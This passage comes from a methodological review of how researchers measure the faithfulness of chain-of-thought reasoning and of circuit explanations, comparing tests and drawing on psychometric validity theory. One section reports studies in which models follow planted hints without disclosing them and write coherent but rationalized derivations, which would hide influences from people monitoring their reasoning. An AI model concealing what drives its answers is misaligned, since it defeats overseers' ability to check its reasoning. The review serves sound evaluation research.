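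GPT-2's perfect score on the hint test also depends on which examples count. Parcalabescu and Frank counted an example as faithful if the hint left the answer unchanged, whereas Young counted only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model that ignores every hint would therefore be 100 percent faithful by the first rule but have no score by the second, because there would be no cases to count.

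Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other (or, for CC-SHAP, with its inputs), but a model could use separate mechanisms to answer and to explain that happen to produce matching results. Parcalabescu and Frank consider consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

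They are right that passing such a test can't prove an explanation faithful. But psychologists also infer anxiety from outward signs, so a test isn't disqualified just because it works from outputs. It does need other support, and the obvious kind would have been agreement with other tests. A failure is also hard to interpret, because tests that corrupt the reasoning are based on the assumption that the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer. A model that has already learned that platypuses lay eggs can still answer B when its reasoning is replaced with a row of dots.

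Some of the disagreement comes from unreliable tests. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the tests three times on one task with seven of the models. The results of the existing tests varied a lot because the models wrote different explanations each time, while the results of CC-SHAP varied much less.

Measures taken inside the model can also disagree. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, recorded which autoencoder latents were active when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They measured how much the two sets overlapped and how far the probability of the answer fell when they ablated the latents in both sets. Of the examples with above-median overlap, 54 percent also had an above-median drop in probability, compared with the 50 percent expected if the two measures were unrelated.

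### Pairs with a known winner

Because the tests disagree, they can't all be measuring the same thing well, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones are at fault. To find out, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such explanations by editing what a model treats as true. They edited one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "she is a researcher" should then be faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. For the first copy, a good test should rate that explanation as more faithful than "she is a lawyer".

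Their score, a version of diagnosticity, is the share of pairs in which the test rates the right explanation higher. Guessing would give 0.5. The first number in each cell is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the second for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
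| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

The paraphrasing test scored above 0.5 in all eight cells, but never by much, and the difference was significant in only five. On fact-checking, the filler test did very well with Qwen but much worse than guessing with Gemma, where it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher. The filler test turns both explanations into nearly the same row of dots, so its result depends mostly on which explanation makes the model more confident of its answer, and that can differ between models for many reasons.

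These scores use the continuous versions of the corruption tests. With the yes-or-no versions, Qwen's score for early answering on fact-checking fell from 0.75 to 0.03, probably because this formula counts ties as failures, as Chan and colleagues' formula did.

The pairs are useful only if the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the edited model predicted the supposedly faithful explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on analogies, probably because what the model had already learned about famous capitals interfered. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 and 0.32 on analogies are therefore almost impossible to interpret.

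The scores in the fact-checking column also depend on the editing method. The researchers made these edits by putting the false fact in the prompt. When they changed Qwen's weights instead, the score for early answering fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and the score for filler tokens fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They report a strong correlation (0.91) between the results of the two methods on this task, but a few tests with scores near zero under both would be enough to produce one. These problems undermine any ranking of the tests, but not the researchers' main conclusion that the tests often do no better than guessing.

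### Training on one test and scoring on the rest

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that learns to do better on one test also does better on others. They studied three models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. They used six measures: the four corruption tests, CC-SHAP, and unlearning, scored as the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. They left out the hint test because its results depend heavily on how researchers detect a mention.

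A model wrote 40 chains of thought per question, and the researchers scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain (supervised fine-tuning) or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one (direct preference optimization). Finally, they scored the trained model on every measure. They used CC-SHAP only for this final scoring, because it takes a lot of compute.

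| Trained on | Scored on | Questions | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| one corruption test | another corruption test | OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| one corruption test | another corruption test | LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| one corruption test | unlearning | both | 40 of 48 |
| unlearning | corruption tests and CC-SHAP | OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| unlearning | corruption tests and CC-SHAP | LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

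Each total of 72 counts the combinations of four training targets, three other tests, three models and two training methods. The last row has only 25 cases because Sun and colleagues excluded the results for Llama after supervised fine-tuning on LogiQA, which were exceptionally bad on the contextual measures (their name for the corruption tests and CC-SHAP). With those results included, the row would be 24 of 30.

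The researchers conclude that the two kinds of measure are positively linked but asymmetric, with training on unlearning giving more consistent gains. The counts hardly support the claim about consistency. Training on unlearning succeeded in 47 of 55 cases (85 percent), compared with 83 percent in the other direction, and its rate drops to 80 percent if the excluded model is counted. The size of the gains is better evidence of an asymmetry. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens improved the unlearning score by about 79 percent as much as direct training did, while training on early answering improved it by about 23 percent as much.

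### How many improvements would chance produce?

If training moved each score up or down at random, about 36 of the 72 cases would improve. If the cases were independent, the standard deviation would be 4.2, so 45 would be mildly surprising and 51 very surprising. But they aren't independent, because three cases come from each trained model. If those three scores always rose or fell together, the standard deviation would be 7.3, making 45 unremarkable and 51 borderline. The 40 of 48 is stronger evidence because each case is a separately trained model, though all of them were trained from the same three originals. The 55 cases in the opposite direction come from only 11 trained models.

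Results also differ widely between pairs of tests, which the totals don't show. Training on either the early answering test or the filler tokens test improved the score on the other in 20 of 24 cases. Both tests remove reasoning and measure whether the answer changes, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. Training on added mistakes improved the paraphrasing score in only 4 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing test rewards a model for being insensitive to changes in its reasoning, while the other corruption tests reward sensitivity.

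Some of the failures to transfer weren't noise. The researchers computed confidence intervals for Gemma on LogiQA, and five of the eight models trained on a corruption test did reliably worse on the unlearning test. If both kinds of test measured the same thing, training that improves a model on one shouldn't reliably make it worse on the other, so either the corruption tests or the unlearning test must be measuring something else in Gemma.

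Even where scores rise together, the cause may be training in general. Sun and colleagues compare each trained model with the untrained one, so a gain includes every effect of training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every configuration, by 6 to 8 points on average and in one case from 79 to 99 percent. If training makes a model assign higher probability to its answers, that probability can fall further when researchers damage the model's reasoning. This would raise three of the four corruption scores without any change in faithfulness. It can't explain all of the transfer, though, because accuracy on LogiQA barely moved and transfer there was at least as common.

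On OpenBookQA, training on the filler-tokens test raised the unlearning score by 0.040, almost as much as the 0.048 gained by training on the unlearning test itself. This is a further reason for suspicion. The two tests may measure the same property, or most of the gain may come from any training of this sort. Training the same models on chains picked at random, or picked only for reaching the right answer, would help to separate these explanations. Only a gain larger than those controls produce would count as convergence.

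Sun and colleagues also read the chains of thought where Qwen's scores had risen most. Large gains shared by several corruption tests usually came from reasoning that fitted the final answer better, whether or not the answer was right. In one example, the model was asked which wheel would stop a car fastest. After training, its response claimed that wet brake pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Gains that appeared only on the adding-mistakes test came with shorter chains of thought. At most three of the 20 largest gains on unlearning were also among the 20 largest on any one corruption test, so measures that improved together on average mostly improved on different questions. The researchers say they did not set out to verify that any of these measures is valid.

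### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Studies that plant hints in prompts usually count a model's reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't acknowledge a hint that changed the answer. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25 percent of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39 percent. Young, who set out to extend these results, is concerned about safety, because someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning would miss an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

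Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list everything that shaped a computation spread over billions of weights, so leaving something out doesn't make the rest false. They planted hints in questions for three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80 percent of the chains of thought affected by the hints did not mention them. They then ran other tests on these supposedly unfaithful chains of thought. More than 20 percent passed the filler-token test in many settings, and up to 60 percent did in one. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half passed the unlearning test, among the cases where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Gemma 3 4B did better on the filler-token test and worse on the unlearning test.

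Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought per question and computed the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", this chance rose to nearly 90 percent for Gemma with 16 samples. They take the rise as a sign that the single texts were merely incomplete. But taking more samples raises this chance whenever a model mentions the hint some of the time. If every sample independently has a 10 percent chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 will do so 81 percent of the time, and a user normally reads only one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the measure does distinguish between cases, because the chance hardly rose for hints hidden in metadata or in visual markers. It seems to separate hints that a model sometimes mentions from hints that it almost never mentions. That is useful, but it doesn't show that any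 particular text that left out the hint was merely incomplete.

Their causal analysis, which is harder to dismiss, found that part of a hint's influence can run through the reasoning even when the text never mentions the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives a possible example. Llama 3.1 8B answered E to an algebra problem, but when given a hint pointing to B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the hint. The derivation may well have led the model to B. If so, the text would pass the filler test but still fail the hint test, and a reader would not know why the model had reasoned toward B.

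The two sides are partly arguing about different properties. One is whether the text affects the answer, and the other is whether it discloses what influenced the model. Zaman and Srivastava are right that failing to mention an influence doesn't by itself show that the text played no part in the answer. But for someone watching for hidden influences, an omission can be as harmful as a false statement, even if the text passes the filler test.

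Even researchers who agree that reasoning is unfaithful when it fails to acknowledge a hint have to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Young applied three methods to the same texts, and they differed most on sycophancy hints, which attribute an answer to a person. A phrase search backed by a panel of language models rated 97.3 percent of these cases faithful, while a single judge rated 53.9 percent faithful. Only the first method detected an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only the second did in 2 cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.06. For hints about grading, the two rates were within 3 percentage points of each other, but kappa was only 0.42 because the methods disagreed about many individual texts.

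The models' ranking also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Results also depend on which text researchers examine. In Young's companion study, a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' hidden reasoning, compared with about 28.6 percent of the answers shown to the user.

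### Human labels and constructed answer keys

Another way to judge the tests is to compare them with human verdicts. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. The experts counted reasoning as unfaithful if it was made up afterwards to justify an answer or if its steps didn't really connect. Their agreement was high (kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but this was after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve.

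Angdembay and colleagues compared several measures with these labels. They used the AUROC, the probability that a measure gives a random unfaithful text a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is what chance would produce.

| Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing single steps | 0.349 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 |
| A language model as judge | 0.782 |

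The step-removal measure gave better scores to the texts that the experts had called unfaithful. The researchers argue that a model that can solve a problem will recover when one step is removed, so its answer depends little on any single step. A model that is rationalizing an answer may have no other way to reach it. The scores for this measure came from only two of the four models.

A wrong answer predicted unfaithfulness about as well as any measure except the judge, because 69 percent of the unfaithful texts ended in wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues therefore looked at right and wrong answers separately. Among wrong answers, none of the automatic measures did detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUROC was 0.679, compared with 0.830 among right answers. A measure can therefore seem to detect unfaithfulness when it mainly detects wrong answers, which is a failure of discriminant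 validity.

The human labels are open to doubt because the experts couldn't see what the model had computed. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using people's opinions to test faithfulness for this reason. The most common sign of unfaithfulness the experts found was skipped steps, which Zaman and Srivastava might call incompleteness instead. The judge may also do well partly because, like the experts, it reads the text and looks for flaws, so it could make the same errors they did.

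Step removal also tended to score texts labeled unfaithful as more faithful than those labeled faithful when the labels didn't depend on human opinion. Angdembay and colleagues had assigned these labels by checking whether a hint the text didn't mention had changed the answer. This makes it less likely that the experts' judgments caused the earlier reversal, but the labels assume that leaving out such a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful, which is the point in dispute.

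Researchers can also construct cases where they know in advance whether the reasoning is faithful. According to Angdembay and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this in 2026, and measures that perturb the reasoning also scored below chance there. But most of the reasoning that people want to check doesn't come with a known answer about whether it is faithful.

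## What would a convergent and discriminant validity test look like?

Researchers can check whether their measures correlate as they should if they measure the intended constructs, even when nobody knows which explanations are faithful. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix for this purpose. It is a table of correlations among scores for at least two traits (their word for constructs), each measured by at least two methods.

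### Traits crossed with methods

Suppose children who score high on an honesty questionnaire also score high on a courtesy questionnaire. The two traits may go together, or some children may tick the flattering answers on both. To tell which, a researcher has to measure both traits in another way too, for instance by asking classmates. Campbell and Fiske therefore treated every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend partly on the trait and partly on the method used to measure it.

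Crossing traits with methods gives four kinds of correlation:

| The two scores share | Position in the matrix | Expected size |
|---|---|---|
| trait and method | reliability diagonal | highest |
| trait only | validity diagonal | high |
| method only | beside the reliability diagonal | lower |
| neither | beside the validity diagonal | lowest |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. First, the correlations on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero. Second, they should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method. Published tests often failed even this weak condition. Third, they should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, a condition Campbell and Fiske thought tests typically failed. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same way under every method. If honesty correlates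 more with courtesy than with poise on questionnaires, it should do so in classmates' ratings too.

One of their examples used data that Truman Kelley, who named the jangle fallacy, published with A. C. Krey in 1934. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of different traits correlated at .63 to .78. The two measures of the same trait correlated at only .10 to .16, even though these were the four most valid of the eight traits in the study. A child's courtesy rating therefore predicted the same child's honesty rating far better than it predicted the child's courtesy score on the word-association test.

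### Two invented matrices for circuits

Suppose a researcher collects 100 circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. She scores each one for faithfulness and for completeness, measuring completeness with Marks and colleagues' test, which ablates the circuit. She measures both properties twice, once with mean ablation and the logit difference, and once with resampling ablation and the KL divergence. She reverses scores where necessary so that higher is always better. She then repeats every measurement on fresh prompts to get the reliabilities, which are in parentheses. All the numbers are invented, and the validity diagonal is in bold.

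Matrix one:

| | Faithfulness, mean | Completeness, mean | Faithfulness, resampling | Completeness, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, mean | (0.90) | | | |
| Completeness, mean | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Faithfulness, resampling | **0.75** | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Completeness, resampling | 0.15 | **0.75** | 0.30 | (0.90) |

Matrix two:

| | Faithfulness, mean | Completeness, mean | Faithfulness, resampling | Completeness, resampling |
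|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, mean | (0.90) | | | |
| Completeness, mean | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
| Faithfulness, resampling | **0.25** | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Completeness, resampling | 0.15 | **0.25** | 0.70 | (0.90) |

Matrix one meets the first three conditions. The fourth doesn't apply because with only two traits, there is no pattern among traits to compare. Matrix two meets the second condition but clearly fails the third.

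A simple model shows what the failure means. Assume that each score is a sum of uncorrelated parts: something common to all four scores, something specific to the trait, something specific to the method, and a remainder. If each part makes up the same share of the variance in every score, the correlation between two scores is the total of the shares they have in common:

neither trait nor method shared = common

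trait shared = common + trait

method shared = common + method

In matrix one, the common share is 0.15, the trait's share is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60, and the method's share is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. In matrix two, the trait's share is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, and the method's share is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. So in matrix two, more than half of the variation in a "faithfulness" score comes from how circuits respond to one kind of ablation, and a tenth comes from whatever distinguishes faithfulness from completeness.

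A researcher could easily commit both fallacies with the second set of scores. The two faithfulness scores share about 6 percent of their variance (0.25²), so treating them as the same measurement would be the jingle fallacy. Faithfulness and completeness under mean ablation share 49 percent, so a paper that reported them as two separate strengths of a circuit would come close to the jangle fallacy.

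A weakness of this design is that each method combines a way of replacing activations with a formula for scoring the output. If the two faithfulness scores disagree, either could be the cause. To find out which, the researcher would need to test the two missing combinations, mean ablation with KL divergence and resampling with the logit difference. Faithfulness and completeness may themselves also be related, since a circuit that contains more of the mechanism should do better on both. Campbell and Fiske advised including traits that ought to be independent, so the researcher could score the same circuits on an unrelated task, such as completing years. If IOI faithfulness correlated strongly with those scores, it would probably reflect something general about the circuits, such as their size.

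### Circuits, prompts or models

A correlation requires a list of things that each have two scores. In the invented matrices these things are circuits, but they could also be prompts or whole models, and the correlation can change depending on which is used.

The correlation between two methods can change with the choice of circuits. Suppose three small circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 by one method and 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 by another. Three large circuits score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 by the first method and 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 by the second. The methods correlate at 0.96 across all six circuits but at −1 among circuits of the same size. The 0.96 is correct, but it would mislead anyone choosing between two circuits of the same size.

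A matrix from another field shows a similar effect in real data. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression prediction, treated nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. Scores for the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, and scores for different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. When the researchers first subtracted each participant's own average, the figures became 0.62 and −0.07. Much of the apparent link between symptoms had come from participants who scored higher or lower on everything. (Subtracting an average also pushes correlations down automatically, so the negative sign means little.)

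The test should correlate measures across the same kind of unit that the claim is about. Correlations across prompts show whether two measures identify the same inputs as badly explained, which matters to someone who wants an explanation of one decision. Tomsett and colleagues similarly correlated their measures across images. A claim that one model reasons more faithfully than another needs correlations across models. Desai and colleagues used 53 models when they adapted the matrix to benchmarks, but circuit studies often have only a handful. With five models, an observed correlation of 0.75 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.98. With 100 independent circuits, the range narrows to 0.65 to 0.82, though circuits from the same search program are hardly independent.

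### The closest real attempt

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of this kind for interpretability measures. The paper defines a concept as any function that takes an activation and returns a strength, so both neurons and autoencoder latents qualify. The researchers sampled 100 of each from the middle layer of Pythia 70M and scored them on about 330,000 tokens of text.

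Their traits were faithfulness and readability. They measured faithfulness by changing the concept's strength and recording the effect on the model's output. They changed the strength in two ways, by removing the concept completely or by increasing it by a tiny amount. They measured the effect in four ways, using the model's loss, the KL divergence, the logit of the token it predicted and the logit of the correct token. One of the eight combinations was too slow, which left seven measures.

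Readability meant how easily people can understand a concept. Six of the seven readability measures scored how closely related certain words are, either the words that activate the concept most strongly (input readability) or the words that the concept makes more likely (output readability). The seventh was a version of the automatic interpretability score.

Li, Jin and colleagues first dropped four of the 14 measures because their reliability was below 0.9. The automatic interpretability score changed too much when they ran it twice on the same concepts. The other three, including a faithfulness measure that combined the tiny increase with the loss, gave inconsistent results on different batches of text.

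They reported the remaining correlations as Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.5 means that two measures put 75 percent of pairs in the same order.

| Measures compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness with faithfulness | about 0.5 on average |
| Faithfulness with readability | 0.0 to 0.3 |
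| Input readability with output readability | below 0.15 |

This is roughly the pattern the constructs predict, and Li, Jin and colleagues read it that way. But they didn't use any single method to measure both traits. They measured faithfulness by changing activations and readability mostly by comparing words, so a low correlation between the two could come from the difference in method alone. The table can't test the condition that Campbell and Fiske expected most measures to fail.

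The agreement among faithfulness measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Measures agreed more when they shared a method of changing the activation or of measuring the effect, which is a sign of method variance. All of them intervened on the same concept in the same layer. Latents also did better than neurons on every measure the researchers compared, so if the correlations pool the two groups, that difference alone would raise the correlations, as circuit size did in the example with six circuits.

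The comparison between input and output readability is more convincing because the researchers applied the same word-similarity formulas to both, and the scores still hardly correlated. "Readability" therefore seems to cover two different properties. Three people also rated the same concepts, and the best formula's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.70 for input readability and 0.80 for output readability. Faithfulness had no comparable check, since people can't see whether a concept affects the model.

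### No filled-in matrix from 2025 or 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the full matrix to measures of faithfulness, circuits or features, though several include parts of it. For example, Sun and colleagues compared six measures of whether written reasoning is faithful but did not measure a second trait.

Mechanistic Validity, a framework published online in 2026, has the most detailed plan. Its traits are the circuits for different tasks, and its methods are ways of finding circuits. A researcher would run each method on each task and compare the resulting lists of components. The IOI circuits found by two different methods should be more alike than the IOI and Greater-Than circuits found by one method. If they aren't, that method may be selecting the same prominent heads for every task. This would test methods of finding circuits, whereas the invented matrices test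 methods of scoring them.

The framework also proposes a threshold for agreement in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C5 — Convergent Validity*. Two methods agree on a small circuit if their lists have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.5, so two lists of 12 heads would have to share at least eight. The methods must also come from different families of evidence. The framework's developers report a case in which a method that reads the weights and one that estimates effects from gradients had almost no overlap.

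They recommend treating such a disagreement as a finding in itself. One method may be flawed, the two may detect different real properties, or the construct may be too vague. Campbell and Fiske gave nearly the same list of explanations in 1959, which also included the possibility that neither method works.

### Noise limits how far measures can agree

A low correlation on the validity diagonal can also be the product of noise. Under the standard assumption that errors in the two scores are unrelated, the relation is:

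observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Two measures with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 can't be expected to correlate above √0.30, or about 0.55, even if they measure the same thing. In Kelley and Krey's data, the classmates' ratings of courtesy had a reliability of .82 but the association test had only .28, so the ceiling on their correlation was .48. Dividing the observed correlation of .13 by .48 gives an estimated true correlation of .27, so most of the disagreement remains after correcting for noise.

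In matrix two, where the reliabilities are 0.90, the same correction raises the observed 0.25 only to 0.28. If the reliabilities were 0.30, it would raise it to 0.83, and the two faithfulness scores could be measuring nearly the same thing. But the correlation of 0.70 between different traits would then be above the ceiling of 0.30, which is possible only if the scores for those traits share errors. This can easily happen by accident. When a researcher computes faithfulness and completeness on the same prompts, an unusually easy sample can raise both. She should therefore use a separate sample for each of the four scores.

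More prompts usually make a score more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

new reliability = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is the current reliability and n is how many times larger the new sample is. In Mechanistic Validity's example, a score with a reliability of 0.6 on 50 prompts would reach 0.75 on 100. The formula applies only to variation that the extra prompts average out. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one search method's circuits change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and adding a thousand sentences from the original template would not reduce that variation.

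Correlations between measures also depend on how much the circuits in the sample differ in faithfulness. If every circuit were equally faithful, even two perfect measures would show no correlation. A researcher who keeps only the best circuits before comparing measures should therefore expect low correlations.

### Where the trait ends and the method begins

Shared methods can cause the opposite problem, agreement without a shared trait. Mechanistic Validity rejects zero ablation and mean ablation as an independent pair because both intervene on activations and have the same weaknesses. By that standard, mean and resampling ablation aren't independent either. Even the 0.75 in matrix one would be closer to reliability than to validity, because both scores describe circuits that receive unusual inputs.

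The framework's developers would accept an intervention paired with an analysis of the weights. This pairing is feasible for deciding which heads belong to a circuit. It is much harder for faithfulness scores, because reading the weights gives a list of components, not a number for how well a circuit accounts for the model's behavior.

The line between trait and method also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Campbell and Fiske illustrated this with R. L. Thorndike's data, in which social intelligence had failed as a trait. They rearranged the correlations to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social and abstract content as the methods. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity, with correlations of .48 and .47, but memory did not.

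We can swap the traits and methods in matrix two in the same way. Let the traits be "how a circuit performs among average activations" and "how it performs among activations from another prompt", and let faithfulness and completeness be two methods of measuring each. The same-trait correlations are now 0.70 and the same-method correlations 0.25, so the matrix looks good. The scores were consistently measuring something other than what their names implied. Anyone who agrees with Miller and colleagues that the ablation is part of the question might prefer this arrangement. Shanklin and colleagues break every faithfulness measure down into a set of comparisons, a way of assessing each one and a way of combining the results, and any of these could belong to the trait or to the method.

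Psychologists haven't settled this for their own tests. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh and colleagues say that statistical models of such matrices remain hard to use, partly because distinctions between traits and methods are ambiguous. The models also often fail to reach a solution, and researchers disagree about which version is best.

### Constructs made up of their indicators

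The matrix makes sense only if the trait produces the scores. Psychologists call such constructs reflective. Anxiety, for example, is supposed to cause both sweating palms and worried answers, so the two should correlate. Other constructs are formative, meaning that their indicators make them up. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and occupation. It doesn't matter much whether these correlate, because a teacher can have a good education and a low income without either being measured wrongly.

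Some uses of "faithfulness" are formative, meaning that the items measured define the construct. Removing an item changes what the construct is, whereas removing one of several anxiety questionnaires leaves anxiety as it was. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores circuits on six "pillars", each meant to catch a distinct failure, so low correlations among them would not be worrying. The important questions for a construct like this are whether the list contains the right items and how to weight them, and correlations can't settle either.

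Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accurate representation of the model's reasoning process. This definition is reflective, meaning that an accurate explanation should do well on many tests because it is accurate. Researchers who adopt it can't dismiss low correlations between tests by calling faithfulness multidimensional. Those who instead treat faithfulness as a checklist still need each item to measure what its name implies. If sufficiency is one of six items, for example, they can measure it in two ways and see whether the results agree.

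### Changing the trait and watching the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, raise a more basic objection. They define a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation can't establish either condition. For example, shoe size correlates strongly with height, but a foot gauge doesn't measure height.

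The same doubt applies to matrix one. Suppose both faithfulness scores rise whenever a circuit contains more of the late attention heads, whose results go almost directly to the output. The scores would agree under both ablations, and could differ from completeness, even if the circuit had the earlier steps wrong. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that validation should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

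Psychologists find this hard because they can't raise someone's intelligence by a known amount. But interpretability researchers who know a model's mechanism can damage the correct circuit step by step and see whether its score falls. Bayat Makou and colleagues mention Tracr as a source of such models. It turns a program into the weights of a small transformer, so the correct circuit follows from the program. InterpBench supplies small models trained to follow a specified mechanism. In these models, Geng and colleagues found altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness than the known circuit while reproducing much less of the model's behavior.

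Similar checks exist for features. In the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, making the known directions more correlated improved the autoencoders' reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, but slightly lowered their ability to detect the individual features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested discriminant validity directly by varying how often texts about science were also positive in tone, since a detector for science shouldn't respond to positive tone. Probes identified the two concepts far better than other methods did, but they became much worse once the concepts correlated at 0.9.

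However, models with known mechanisms are small and unusual, and a measure that works on them may fail on a large language model. Their correct circuits are also open to some doubt, since Miller and colleagues showed that an edge can belong to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling. Borsboom and colleagues' first condition is a problem too. If 85 subnetworks of one tiny network all compute XOR perfectly, someone has to define what would make one more faithful than another before any score can measure it.

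Known-groups comparisons require less knowledge. Researchers take groups that must differ on the trait and check that their scores differ in the right direction. Zaman and Srivastava did this for written reasoning with their edited models. For circuits, the usual comparison is with random circuits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports faithfulness and completeness for both random and discovered circuits. *MechRL* (2026) trained an AI agent to search for circuits. A circuit had to do better than a random subgraph of the same size and contain the components that people had found earlier, and removing it had to destroy the behavior.

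Comparison with a random circuit is an easy test, though, and circuits that people found by hand may be wrong. Li, Yu and colleagues, whose protocol covers measures of social concepts in text, recommend adding borderline cases to the clearly high and clearly low ones. For circuits, these could be versions of a known circuit with one or two wrong edges. A measure that can't rank those is of little use for choosing between two plausible circuits.

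Researchers can also test whether a high score predicts something that people want from an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines explanation utility as a difference between two probabilities:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people predict a model's answers correctly 65 percent of the time on their own and 80 percent with an explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.15. A similar formula measures whether it helps them fix the model's errors. But an explanation can help people for reasons unrelated to how the model works, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the meaningless highlights.

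Predicting the effect of an edit is a stricter test. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), an evaluator used each explanation of a game-playing model to predict what the model would do in a changed situation. The researchers then made the change and ran the model. One system's answers to "why" questions led to correct predictions only 8 percent of the time. The same answers scored 0.90 for informativeness, 1.00 for relevance and 0.99 for fluency, so high scores on those qualities did not show that an explanation was right.

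Editing the input can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output, such as repeated addition and long multiplication. To tell them apart, researchers have to edit an intermediate result inside the model and check whether the effect matches the explanation's prediction.

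## Should the words be standardized, qualified or left plural?

Editing an intermediate result can show that an explanation describes the wrong mechanism. That makes the explanation unfaithful only if faithfulness means describing the mechanism correctly. No validity test can settle what faithfulness means, because researchers have to say what a measure is for before they can test it. They could agree on one definition, give every measure its own name, or keep the shared word and justify the definition they use each time. Shanklin and colleagues argue for keeping the shared word.

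### Why two measures with one name disagree

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement, and each calls for a different response.

People may hold competing concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness and privacy. One person might call an explanation faithful only if it describes how the model internally computes its output, while another might only require that removing the words the explanation marks lowers the model's score. Better measurement won't settle their disagreement, which is about what makes an explanation accurate.

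People may also share a concept that is incomplete. For example, they may agree that an explanation must be accurate without specifying what the explanation claims. A rationale that selects "loved" from a review could mean that the model needed this word, or that this word alone was enough. The sensible response is to ask which claim matters for their purpose.

Or people may agree on exactly what to measure but make different errors in measuring it. They can then use tests like Campbell and Fiske's to find the better measure.

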